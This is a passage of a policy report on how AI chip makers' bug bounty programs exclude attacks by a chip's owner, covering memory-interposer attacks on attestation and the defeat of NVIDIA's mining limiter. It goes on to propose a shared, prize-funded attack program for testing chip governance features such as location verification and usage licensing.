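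Neither study covers physical attacks on chips, but the five attacks on the original RP2350 allow a small test of whether other weaknesses remained. Each attack used a different weakness. If the chip had only five weaknesses, all equally easy to find, five people searching at random would all have picked different ones less than 4 percent of the time. The chance is 30 percent with 10 weaknesses and 58 percent with 20, so there were probably more than five. But the attackers didn't search at random. A laser specialist and an ion beam laboratory were unlikely to find the same weakness, so the lack of overlap partly reflects their equipment. Ledger's later attack on the repaired chip is more direct evidence that weaknesses remained.

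Collisions at Pwn2Own, where an attack uses a flaw the vendor already knew about, allow a similar check on vendors' lists of flaws. Only 10 of the 36 successful attacks in Berlin in 2026 were collisions, so those lists were far from complete.

### How AI shortens the life of a result

All these estimates describe the people searching at a particular time, and in 2026 AI tools are changing how fast people find flaws. Ellis argues that AI changes the timing for both attackers and defenders. Bynario, the startup that ran into Apple's limit on reports, found exploits in 2026 at more than a hundred times the rate at which it had reported them to Apple in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the company may not have worked on Apple products for all of 2025 and the newer exploits may be less serious. Calif.io's five-day exploit for Apple's M5 chip and the surge of fixes in Chrome also suggest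 a large change, at least for software.

Suppose that AI makes a search only ten times faster. Then 10,000 hours of searching with the old tools equal 1,000 hours with the new ones, and the upper limit on the rate of flaws becomes ten times higher. This can reverse the comparison between the two vendors. If Vendor B was tested in 2023 and Vendor A in late 2026 with current tools, Vendor B's limit would be one flaw per 129 of today's hours, while Vendor A's would still be one per 333. Vendor A's clean record would then be the better evidence, even though its test was a tenth as long.

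Faster searching also helps the vendor, which can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. If the number of flaws is limited, a product that has survived a thorough AI search deserves more trust than an older product with an equally clean record. Chips that customers already own benefit less, because new tools can find flaws in their hardware that no update can fix.

Evidence about physical attacks probably goes out of date more slowly. AI can help an attacker read firmware, sort through power measurements or choose where to aim, but Plin's photographs of the RP2350 took about 55 hours of exposures, and somebody had to open the package by hand. Published work may matter more here, such as Courdesses's laser design and Plin's account of where to aim.

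AI tools also distort the measures. Researchers who use the same model to search the same code will tend to find the same flaws, and the large overlap will make the product look nearly free of other flaws when they have only exhausted what that model can find. Hours also become a poor measure of effort when one person can run 50 AI agents overnight. To compare results from different years, a tester would have to record which models the searchers used and how much they spent on computing, as well as the hours they worked.

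## What AI chip makers' programs cover today

A buyer can't infer anything from a prize without knowing who searched for flaws, for how long and what they found. Almost no such record exists for AI chips, largely because of the makers' rules. NVIDIA, Intel, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei all accept reports of security flaws from outsiders. None of them publicly offers money for opening a server and defeating a protection on its AI chips, although an attacker who owns the chip could do that to a governance feature.

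### NVIDIA's two public programs

NVIDIA runs both of its programs through Intigriti, a company that hosts bounties for many organizations. Only the public bug bounty pays. It covers two pieces of software, the Container Toolkit and the CUDA Toolkit, the second of which developers use to write programs for NVIDIA's GPUs. The top reward is $15,000. At its Berlin contest, Pwn2Own paid $50,000 for a Container Toolkit escape, so a researcher with a good exploit has little reason to take it to NVIDIA first.

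Even for this software, the bounty's rules exclude attacks by the server's owner. NVIDIA rejects Container Toolkit reports that assume the attacker already controls the infrastructure underlying the containers or can use it to start containers. The owner can do both from the start.

NVIDIA's separate disclosure program accepts reports on all the company's products, including its GPUs, but pays nothing. Both programs exclude attacks that require physical access to "a victim's computer/device". That wording implies the attacker and the owner are different people. A smuggler who unlocks their own GPU has no obvious victim, so it isn't clear whether the exclusion applies. A report on such an attack would fit the program awkwardly anyway, because NVIDIA asks researchers to explain how a flaw harms the product's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and removing a usage limit makes the chip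 more available to its owner.

NVIDIA may also pay for hardware flaws through private bounties. In *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program*, Barlow (2025) announced one for NVIDIA products and another for "core AI elements". Neither has public terms, so a buyer can't tell whether they cover chips, how much they pay or whether anyone has earned one.

### Intel and AMD

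Intel's largest bounties are for hardware, up to $100,000 for a critical flaw, compared with $30,000 for firmware and $10,000 for software. It pays nothing for attacks that require opening the case, and it lists "Owner-Attacker & Physical Access Attacks" as a separate exclusion. Reports of these attacks earn no reputation points on the platform either, though reports about products Intel no longer supports do.

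Intel generally accepts attacks by a malicious kernel. A server's owner controls the kernel, so Intel might pay for an owner's attack that worked entirely through software. It would pay nothing for an attack that required the owner to open the server.

AMD pays up to $30,000 for hardware flaws in the products it lists, which include two generations of EPYC server processors, several Ryzen processors and its newest Radeon gaming cards. The list doesn't include Instinct, AMD's line of AI accelerators for data centers, so flaws in those chips earn no bounty. AMD also excludes any attack that requires opening the case.

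Researchers who report to AMD must keep their findings confidential until the company agrees in writing to publication, even if it has ruled the report out of scope. According to SC Media, AMD extended the rule to out-of-scope reports after a dispute over a flaw in its automatic updater. The researcher waited through a 124-day embargo, and AMD reportedly refused a $10,000 bounty because the attack relied on intercepting network traffic. A researcher who reports a physical attack through the program gets no money and, under this rule, may also lose the right to publish the account that would help buyers most.

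Even if these companies dropped their exclusions, their rewards would be too low for physical work on AI chips. Intel and AMD tell researchers to obtain their own test hardware. A researcher with a 20 percent chance of success can justify spending $3,000 to pursue NVIDIA's top reward, $6,000 for AMD's and $20,000 for Intel's. A $30,000 accelerator exceeds all three budgets, even before counting the researcher's labor and any ruined chips.

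### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google and Amazon design their own AI accelerators, the TPU and Trainium, which outsiders have mostly used through the cloud. The March 2025 version of Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered up to $101,010 for breaking into the company's production systems, plus a 50% bonus for an exceptionally good report. The rules covered cloud products and web services that handle sensitive user data and didn't mention TPU hardware. Google pays far more for attacks on the Titan M security chip in its phones.

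The program run by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives researchers merchandise instead of cash. When the program opened in September 2024, the security researcher Nick Frichette stressed that it was not a bug bounty, The Stack reported. The terms don't mention Trainium. They rule out attacks that need physical access to a device unless AWS has authorized them in writing, and anyone who attacks AWS data centers faces permanent disqualification.

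Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips, accepts security reports on all its products. Huawei's *Reporting Vulnerabilities and Security Incident Leads*, updated in September 2026, mentions a bug bounty but doesn't give payment amounts or say what the bounty covers. Earlier accounts describe invitation-only programs for its phones, including one for Android models, covered by XDA Developers, and a European one managed by the bounty company Zerocopter. Outsiders can't tell from these sources whether Huawei pays anyone to attack Ascend.

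The Cyber Security Association of China's *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025) took effect on May 28, 2026. Such a specification could give laboratories common requirements, as a protection profile does under Common Criteria, but it doesn't invite outsiders to attack the chips.

| Program | What is in scope | Top price | Physical and owner attacks | Publication | Who can't take part |
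|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, public bounty | Container Toolkit and CUDA Toolkit | $15,000 | Excludes physical access to "a victim's" device | Only with NVIDIA's written consent | People in comprehensively sanctioned regions or on sanctions lists |
| NVIDIA, disclosure program | All products, including GPUs | Nothing | Same exclusion | Only with NVIDIA's written consent | People in countries under US sanctions; recent NVIDIA staff |
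| Intel | Intel's hardware, firmware, software and cloud services | $100,000 | No reward; attacks by a malicious kernel generally count | Only with Intel's written consent | Residents of countries under US embargo; recent Intel staff |
| AMD | Listed EPYC, Ryzen and Radeon products | $30,000 | No reward if the attacker must open the case | Only with AMD's written consent, even if out of scope | Residents and nationals of countries under US sanctions; recent AMD staff |
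| Google, cloud program | Cloud products and web services | $101,010, before any bonus | No rule for hardware | No general rule; selling a flaw privately usually forfeits the reward | People in sanctioned territories; no rewards in Russia |
| AWS | Cloud services | Merchandise | Only with written authorization | After AWS has dealt with the flaw | People whom sanctions or trade rules exclude |
| Huawei | All products for reports; bounty scope not public | Not public | Not public | Huawei asks for silence until customers have a fix | Not public |

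Having any published terms puts these companies ahead of much of the AI industry. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no established process for handling reports of flaws.

None of the programs' terms exclude residents of China by name. Chinese rules allow researchers to report undisclosed flaws to a product's own vendor, so a vendor's bounty could in principle reach researchers whom Pwn2Own can't. But NVIDIA, Intel and AMD all take reports through Intigriti, and a cautious Chinese researcher might worry that this counts as disclosing the flaw to another foreign company.

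### Three attacks on server memory

In the autumn of 2025, academic teams published three attacks that no program in the table would have paid for. They targeted the protected modes of server processors (Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP), which encrypt the memory of a program or a whole virtual machine so that even the server's operator can't read it. Cloud customers use attestation to check that the protection is on.

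All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result until the key changes. An attacker who watches the traffic can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them. With enough known values to compare against, the attacker can work out a secret.

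| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory type | What the researchers defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | The key behind Intel SGX attestation |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5, which newer servers use | Intel SGX and TDX attestation, and secrets inside AMD SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM is cheaper because its interposer makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor doesn't guard. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop it, notes that Intel and AMD had already blocked the team's 2024 attack, BadRAM, with software. BadRAM needed $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes WireTap's interposer as a passive device that researchers can build from second-hand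 electronics. The Hacker News (2025) puts the whole WireTap setup, including the instrument that records the signals, at about $1,000.

Before these attacks, people who relied on the protected modes often argued that tapping server memory required an expensive laboratory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, trace an earlier estimate of about $170,000 to a 2020 study. They built their own setup for less than one percent of that, using tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated, second-hand recording instrument. These prices exclude the researchers' time.

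TEE.fail requires control of the operating system because the researchers' equipment could monitor only one of a server's 16 or more memory channels. They changed the kernel to place the data they wanted on that channel. A thief with a few minutes in a server room might struggle to get this control, but the server's owner has it by default.

### What the attack did to NVIDIA's attestation

Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel server whose attestation status was fully up to date. With the key, they could falsely certify that any program was running under Intel's protection.

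The researchers then attacked systems that combine Intel's protection with NVIDIA's Confidential Compute. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and the systems accepted it. Work on the GPU then ran unprotected while the checks still passed.

The researchers attacked the connection between the GPU's report and the server's. They don't describe breaking into the NVIDIA chip or extracting its identity key. The result would still matter to a regulator who uses attestation to check where chips are and what software they run, because the genuine, correctly configured GPU could be in one building while a different machine does the work. Defeating a license check inside the GPU would require a separate attack.

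If an attacker could use one stolen key to vouch for the servers behind 10,000 GPUs, the interposer would cost 10 cents per GPU. But Sakurai points out that Intel's certificate ties each key to the processor it came from, so a careful regulator could notice thousands of GPUs reporting through the same processor. The attacker would then have to steal a key from each server, repeating the work each time but reusing the same equipment.

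### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD both published short responses on October 28, 2025, the day the researchers released TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said the research did not change the company's earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said AMD did not plan to provide mitigations because it also considered such attacks out of scope.

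The main reason is that cloud providers buy these processors to reassure customers who rent part of a server, and the design assumes that the provider guards the building. Intel had already told reporters that WireTap fell outside "the boundary of protection" it offers, as eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* reports. Keysight (2025) notes that confidential computing, the industry's name for these protected modes, has excluded physical attacks since it began nearly a decade ago.

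Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, varied the encryption with every write, which resisted this kind of attack, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up this stronger method to protect up to a terabyte on servers. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Bounties normally pay for reports that help a vendor fix something, so a vendor gains little by paying for an attack it can't fix and never promised to stop.

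The boundary is more flexible in practice than in the rules. Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM, which needed access to the memory modules, because they could do so in software. In December 2025 AMD released updates for another physical attack that could let an attacker run code on the processor's built-in security component. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack as outside the threat model and the updates as "defense-in-depth". Whether a vendor responds to a physical attack seems to depend at least partly on how easy the attack is to fix.

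Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a bank that rents cloud servers, because the provider is a known company with a reputation to lose and little to gain from tapping its customers' memory. But the likely attacker of a governance feature is the chip's owner, so a vendor that excludes physical attacks leaves out the attacker that matters most to the regulator.

Some blockchain projects let anyone join with a server in any location, provided its attestation checks out, because they want to trust the hardware instead of the operator. Chuang and colleagues attacked several of these systems, including Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of about $57 million whose servers all share one master key. Breaking the protection on a single server was enough to obtain that key and expose the whole network's private data. Anyone who relies on attestation from strangers' machines, as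 a regulator might, is using the technology outside the conditions its makers set.

### What changed in 2026

The programs' terms still contain the exclusions, and a hardware fix doesn't look close. As of 2026, Sakurai considers waiting for one unrealistic because the fix would require redesigning the memory encryption.

Several proposed remedies are meant to establish who controls a machine. Intel has introduced Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which the owner signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, does much the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors. In tests on Intel hardware, it added about five milliseconds to an attestation check. Owners can revoke the certificate when they sell or retire a machine. Some blockchain projects have begun to accept only servers in known cloud data centers.

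These remedies help when the owner is honest. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the endorsing organization's own machines. A regulator could use the remedies to reject chips outside an approved list of cloud companies, which would hinder a smuggler operating from a warehouse. They wouldn't stop an approved company from attacking its own servers, because that company signs the certificates.

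*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that also defeats attestation, using only software. It takes over the security component of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, then exploits weak access controls around the fuses that store the secret behind each chip's attestation keys, and extracts that secret. AMD can't exclude it as a physical attack, but Milan processors belong to an older generation that isn't on the company's bounty list. Reporting such a flaw in Milan through the bounty would therefore earn nothing, although many of those servers may still be running.

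### The mining limiter that owners defeated

Many owners of NVIDIA chips have already attacked one usage restriction on them. In early 2021, Ethereum cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find them. NVIDIA responded with a hash-rate limiter, which detected Ethereum mining and cut the card's speed at that task by about half. The company said the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another, so the limiter was more than a driver setting.

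| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | NVIDIA launches the RTX 3060, the first card with the limiter |
| March 2021 | NVIDIA accidentally publishes a test driver that removes the limiter in some configurations |
| May 2021 | NVIDIA ships revised RTX 3060 cards and adds the limiter to new RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards |
| August 2021 | The mining program NBMiner restores about 70 percent of full speed |
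| February 2022 | Hackers steal data from NVIDIA and later demand that it remove the limiter |
| May 2022 | The mining company NiceHash releases software that restores full speed on most limited cards |
| September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining |

The first defeat came within three weeks and took no work from attackers, because NVIDIA's own driver unlocked the cards. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but miners had already downloaded copies, so it had to change the cards it sold from then on, much as Raspberry Pi did with the RP2350. The older cards stayed unlocked for anyone who kept the driver.

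The later bypasses took more work. NBMiner partially bypassed the limit about six months after the launch, and the full unlock took a little over 14 months. Between those dates, a limited card mined at roughly 70 percent of its normal speed. Tests of a usage limit therefore need to measure how much performance an attacker recovers, since a smuggler might be satisfied with 70 percent of an AI chip's speed.

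NBMiner and NiceHash also distributed their software widely, because they earned fees from the people who mined with it. For each chip, an owner only had to download the software. Nobody published how many hours the one-time development work took, but small software developers were able to do it.

The limiter is an imperfect guide to how a license check on an AI chip would hold up. It had to detect one kind of calculation, and miners could adjust the calculation until the card no longer slowed it down. A chip that stops without a valid license doesn't have to identify what it is calculating. The gaming cards were also sold in shops, so attackers could practice on as many as they could afford. An AI accelerator is much more expensive and harder to obtain, though its owner also has more to gain from unlocking it.

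The money to be made from a bypass mattered as much as the design. Unlocking a card roughly doubled what it could earn. NVIDIA's current terms would pay little or nothing for such a bypass, and its public bounty covers two toolkits but not the graphics driver or the card's firmware. Someone who found a way around a usage limit on an NVIDIA AI chip today could report it through the disclosure program for no payment, or sell it to people who would profit from every chip they unlocked.

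## Designing a shared attack program for AI chip governance features

Chip makers' own programs test almost no attacks by a chip's owner, so a regulator who wants evidence about governance features has to get it elsewhere. Researchers and funders have suggested many parts of a suitable test, but nobody appears to have published a proposal for a bounty that covers more than one maker's AI chips.

### Proposals and funding so far

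Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, has come closest to a shared attack program. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for research on governance features and closed in June 2025. One of its five topics was attacking these features. Applicants could examine the parts they depend on, such as secure boot, attestation and the memory that stores keys, or newly developed features such as location verification. Longview was particularly interested in flaws that a maker can't fix after manufacturing the chip.

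Longview's call suggested paying dedicated teams, running closed competitions in which vetted experts get ample time and resources, or holding competitions open to anyone. The ideal applicant would both carry out its own attacks and run several competitions. Longview wanted the work to find flaws, or to show their absence in a way that would convince people without technical training. This is hard to do, because an unclaimed prize convinces few experts unless they know who tried to win it.

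Longview didn't intend its funding for comparing manufacturers. It required proposals to apply to current hardware, "specifically leading Nvidia GPUs", and testers of a new device to work closely with its developers.

Borrowing categories from a 2024 CNAS study, Longview also argued in its call that ordinary companies would comply without hardware restrictions and that openly hostile states would probably defeat any restriction. The features are most useful against attackers who would cheat but fear getting caught. To deter them, a feature only has to make tampering less attractive than the alternatives. A regulator can therefore count a restriction as successful when unlocking a chip costs more than getting the same computing power some other way, even if somebody can break it.

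Petrie and Aarne propose adding a separate security processor to AI chips, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The design would be open source, so that outsiders could check it for backdoors, and would work with different types of AI chip. If several chipmakers adopted the processor, one test of it would count for all of them. Each chipmaker's way of attaching it would still need its own test, because an attacker might disconnect the processor.

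### What Congress would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The final text had not yet been released.

Representative Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, offered a version as an amendment in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gives the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms on exported AI chips. Within two years, and annually for three years after that, the department would have to assess methods of preventing tampering. The assessment must include "an estimate of the expected costs to implement at-scale methods" of defeating them.

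That estimate is close to the cost per chip of attacking a large number of chips, which is the figure a regulator most needs. But the clauses on the assessment don't explain how to obtain it or require anyone to attack a chip. Commerce could ask the makers for their estimates or commission independent tests. Raspberry Pi's experience suggests that even a careful maker can misjudge how hard its chip is to attack.

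The June text limits which features Commerce would be testing, because it doesn't direct the department to require kill switches, or location verification that needs physical changes to the chip. A requirement for usage licensing would therefore probably have to come from somewhere else, such as an international agreement. Commerce could also accept on-site audits instead of a technical feature, and an attack program can't measure how well audits work. Rehman notes that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which could give an owner time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

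### One goal for each feature

To compare chip makers, a program needs goals that apply to every chip, however its designers built the feature. Each goal also needs a flag, which is a result that nobody could produce without a real attack. Apple's Target Flags do this for software by making an exploit handle a random number, and the operator of a shared program could use random numbers in a similar way.

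| Feature | Attacker's goal | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | The verifier accepts that a chip is at an approved site when it is in another country, more than 500 kilometers away | The verifier's log places the chip at the approved site while the operator has it in its own laboratory |
| Usage licensing | The chip runs at more than half its licensed speed after its license expires | The chip solves a new problem of the operator's choosing faster than an unlicensed chip could |
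| Attestation | The verifier accepts a signed statement that the chip is running approved software when it is running something else | The accepted statement contains the operator's random number, and the output shows that unapproved software processed the same number |

Each goal is defined by the decision the regulator relies on, not by a particular component. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers passed off an attestation from another computer's NVIDIA GPU as their own without breaking into the GPU. Such an attack would win the attestation prize because it makes the verifier accept a false statement.

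The distance in the location goal prevents contestants from winning through ordinary measurement error. Longview considered an accuracy of roughly 100 to 500 kilometers good enough for policy. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool could be an early target. It estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Contestants should be allowed to leave equipment at the approved site, since a smuggler could leave a decoy there.

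The half-speed threshold in the licensing goal reflects experience with NVIDIA's mining limiter, when owners willingly used a bypass that restored only 70 percent of a card's speed. Contestants would have to demonstrate this attack on a chip from the operator's stock, because otherwise they could do the calculation on another GPU and submit the answer.

An enclosure that only records tampering needs a different test. An attacker could win by opening it, reaching the chip and closing it again without leaving a mark an inspector would notice. The operator could mix the attacked enclosures with untouched ones and ask inspectors to pick out those that had been opened.

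Governance features can also introduce new risks. If a chip needs a license to run, someone who steals the signing keys or interferes with the license server might be able to shut down other people's chips. The program's operator could add a prize for disabling a chip without its owner's permission. Customers would probably care more about this result than about any other.

### Equal conditions

Each maker would supply the same number of ordinary chips and the same number of opened ones, like those that certification laboratories receive. The operator should also buy a few chips through normal distributors and compare them with the supplied ones, in case a maker has sent unusually well-protected samples.

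Testers also need the same documents from every maker, including firmware, descriptions of the chip's interfaces and the maker's account of which attacks the feature resists. Otherwise, a maker that publishes its design would give testers a head start, and its feature could look weaker. Makers that don't want to publish could provide the documents in confidence.

All attacks by an owner would be in scope, including opening the server, glitching the chip and reading its memory with an ion beam. The rules would still forbid contestants from breaking into a maker's offices, bribing its staff or attacking its customers. A real attacker might do any of these, and one who stole a signing key might not need to attack the chips at all. The final report should therefore state that the program didn't test how well each maker guards its keys.

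Each round should use one firmware version throughout. In Microsoft's Azure Sphere challenge, monthly updates closed the routes that researchers needed to reach the inner protections. The operator could still report urgent flaws to the maker, which could prepare a fix for customers while testers continued with the old version.

### Prizes based on per-chip cost

A single prize list would apply to every maker and feature. The prize amounts would depend on the attack's cost per chip, which matters most when a restriction covers thousands of chips.

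| Cost of each further chip | Prize |
|---|---|
| Under $100 | $500,000 |
| $100 to $1,000 | $250,000 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Over $10,000 | $25,000 |

Contestants benefit from understating the time and equipment their attacks need, so the operator shouldn't rely on their estimates. A separate team would follow the winner's written instructions on ten fresh chips, and the operator would record the hours, the equipment and the number of chips ruined. Certification laboratories already score attacks on the assumption that somebody else will repeat them from a script, which this team would actually do.

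The operator should pay for every attack that uses a different weakness, as Raspberry Pi did in 2024, but with a published limit on payments for each maker. An independent party should hold the money so that neither the makers nor the operator can avoid paying.

### Paid teams and logged hours

An unclaimed public prize could mean that a chip is secure or that few skilled people tried to break it, so the program would also pay teams to spend the same number of hours on each maker's chips. One team could specialize in software and firmware, another in fault injection and side channels, and a third in invasive attacks. Some teams should start with one maker's chip and some with the other's, because if they all started with the same one, they would bring more experience to the second and the comparison would be unfair.

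In this example, each team spends 2,000 hours on each maker's chips, divided equally among the three features. Each maker's chips then receive 6,000 hours of attack, roughly twelve times the three person-months that ENISA suggests for a new smartcard chip. Each feature on those chips receives 2,000 hours, so if no team succeeds against it, the 3/H rule gives an upper limit of one successful attack per 667 hours.

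That limit covers all the methods together. Each kind of attack gets only about 667 hours per feature, so if the laser and glitching specialists find nothing, the limit for their methods alone is one success per 222 hours. Even a generous budget would support only moderately strong claims about any one method. The teams should log their hours by feature and method, whether they used opened chips, which AI models they used, and what they spent on computing.

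Paid teams should also be eligible for the prizes. Otherwise, a team member who found something valuable would have a reason to withhold it and enter it later under a friend's name.

### A budget for two makers

The figures below are illustrative. They assume a price of $30,000 for each AI chip and $250 for each hour of specialist work.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Paid teams | 12,000 hours at $250 | $3,000,000 |
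| Test chips | 80 at $30,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Servers, boards and cooling | Allowance | $600,000 |
| Ion beam rental with an operator | 500 hours at $600 | $300,000 |
| Computing for AI tools | Allowance | $300,000 |
| Repeating successful attacks | 800 hours at $250 | $200,000 |
| Staff, secure laboratory and legal work | Allowance | $1,200,000 |
| Prize fund | $1,500,000 for each maker | $3,000,000 |
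| Total | | $11,000,000 |

The program would spend $8 million even if nobody broke anything. The prize fund could cover one top prize for each feature of each maker's chip, and any money left over would go to the next round.

The program's $11 million cost is large for a philanthropic funder and exceeds the most that Longview expected to award across its whole call, but it is small compared with the value of the chips. Spread over 100,000 chips, fewer than NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence already covers, the cost is $110 per chip, or about 0.4 percent of a $30,000 price. Petrie and Aarne guess that a significant burden on AI developers would typically mean a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent, much more than the program would add.

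The program would have to run again for each new generation of chips and retest older generations. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a generation of chips remains useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. A smaller yearly round on older chips, perhaps 1,000 hours with the latest AI tools, would show whether their attack cost had fallen.

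### The report a regulator would receive

Suppose that nobody manages to fake a location or forge an attestation for either maker's chips, but teams defeat both makers' license checks.

| | First maker | Second maker |
|---|---|---|
| Hours by paid teams | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Outside teams that requested samples | 12 | 3 |
| False location accepted | No success in 2,000 hours | No success in 2,000 hours |
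| Forged attestation accepted | No success in 2,000 hours | No success in 2,000 hours |
| Expired license accepted | Yes, by voltage glitching | Yes, through a firmware flaw |
| One-off cost of the license attack | $120,000 | $200,000 |
| Repeat test on ten chips | Nine unlocked, one ruined | Ten unlocked |
| Per-chip cost | $6,110 | $40 |
| Total per chip, for 10 chips | $18,110 | $20,040 |
| Total per chip, for 10,000 chips | $6,120 | $60 |
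| Can an update fix it? | No | Yes |
| Prize | $100,000 | $500,000 |

Developing the attack on the first maker's chip took 300 hours of work and $15,000 of equipment, and ruined one chip. In the repeat test, ten attempts of ten hours each unlocked nine chips and ruined one. Labor cost $25,000 and the ruined chip cost $30,000, or about $6,110 per unlocked chip. The second maker's flaw took 640 hours and $40,000 of computing to find, but only about ten minutes to use on each chip.

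The second maker's license check is cheaper to defeat for 14 or more chips. If unlocking a chip is worth $5,000 to a smuggler, defeating the second maker's check could be profitable, but defeating the first maker's would not be. Counting successful attacks would make the two makers look equal, and comparing only one-off costs would make the second look better.

However, once the second maker fixes its firmware, the chips it sells from then on may be the stronger choice, provided they refuse to load the old version. Petrie and Aarne describe a common method, in which a chip stores a minimum version number and rejects anything lower. This wouldn't protect chips already sold, because their owners could keep the old firmware. A regulator might therefore prefer the second maker's new chips and worry more about its old ones.

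The rows with no successes are also evidence. At $250 an hour, an upper limit of one success per 667 hours suggests that finding an attack takes at least about $167,000 of labor. This figure can be compared between the two makers because the paid teams spent the same hours on each, even though four times as many outside teams asked for the first maker's chips.

### Switzerland's legal duty to test in public

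A regulator could ask chip makers to join such a program, or a law could require them to. Switzerland similarly required a four-week public test with cash prizes in early 2019, before cantons could use Swiss Post's new electronic voting system. More than 3,000 people registered. They found some minor problems, but nobody got into the electronic ballot box or changed a vote.

Swiss Post also had to publish the system's source code. During the test, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague studied the code and found that an insider could alter votes and still produce a valid-looking proof that the count was correct. Swiss Post withdrew the system. The attack test alone would have suggested that the system was sound, which is a good reason to give testers documents as well as chips.

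Switzerland's electronic voting rules, rewritten in 2022, require the operator to publish its code and documentation and to pay outsiders who report flaws. The Federal Chancellery, instead of the operator, now commissions most of the independent examinations. This avoids the weakness Ross Anderson identified in Common Criteria, where the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory.

The Swiss precedent applies only partly to chips. The 2019 test covered one supplier's system, so it didn't have to treat competitors equally. The Swiss government also decides whether a canton may use electronic voting, which gives it more power over the supplier than most countries have over a foreign chip maker. The United States has similar power over AI chip makers that need its permission to export, and could make participation in the shared program a condition of an export license.

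### Will chip makers cooperate?

Makers may refuse because a public report could embarrass them, expose confidential designs and help a competitor. The industry has also resisted the governance features themselves. Newsroom America reports that NVIDIA representatives told Representative Bill Foster that chip tracking was feasible but never put it in writing. Faisal reports that at a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Jim Banks accused NVIDIA of spending $5 million lobbying against an earlier chip bill. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he didn't recall the remark.

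The operator could buy a maker's chips on the open market and test them without the maker's help, but testers would then have no opened samples or confidential documents. To keep the comparison fair, the operator would have to run a round for every maker using only ordinary chips and public documents. That round would understate what a well-informed attacker could do, but it would still be much better than the current evidence.

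A chipmaker that refuses to take part should appear in the report as "not tested". Refusal doesn't prove weakness, but a regulator could reasonably prefer a competitor's chip if it can estimate the cost of attacking it. The June text of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce require information about security mechanisms from companies involved in designing or selling the chips. That power is for keeping records of exported chips, so it may not extend to requiring samples for attack.

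### Flaws that nobody can repair

The most serious objection is that the program might publish a cheap attack on chips that customers already own. Smugglers would get for free what they might otherwise have paid $200,000 to develop, and no update could fix the chips. Longview most wanted to find hardware flaws of this kind.

Testing early can reduce the damage, because a maker that sends samples before mass production can fix a hardware flaw in the design, or at least in a later revision, as Raspberry Pi did. For flaws that still turn up late, the operator could immediately publish the kind of attack and its cost but give the method only to the regulator and the maker. The regulator could then inspect the affected chips more often or restrict further sales. The June text similarly allows a classified annex to the department's otherwise public reports.

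Secrecy has drawbacks too. Longview strongly preferred open results, and outside experts can't check a figure without knowing the method. Secrecy also doesn't stop others from finding the flaw, and the 2017 studies of rediscovery give different estimates of how quickly that happens. A reasonable compromise would be to withhold the details of attacks that are cheap to repeat until most of the affected chips are out of use, and to publish the expensive ones much sooner, since an invasive attack that costs $10,000 per chip doesn't help a smuggler much.

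### What states know

A government with its own chip laboratories won't enter the program, and it may already have better attacks than the winners. In that case, the results would overstate what an attack would cost that government. A national security agency could privately compare the results with the attacks it knows about and warn the regulator if they look too favorable. But the agency might say nothing so that it can keep an attack for its own use.

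The program is better suited to smugglers and companies that cheat in secret. Even for them, its figures would become too high if a state sold or shared its methods.

### Scarce and expensive test chips

A university team would have difficulty obtaining eighty AI chips, but a chipmaker would not. Chipmakers could also supply chips that fail performance tests because part of the computing circuitry is defective. If the security parts still work, such a chip is nearly as useful for attacking a license check, and the maker probably couldn't have sold it at full price.

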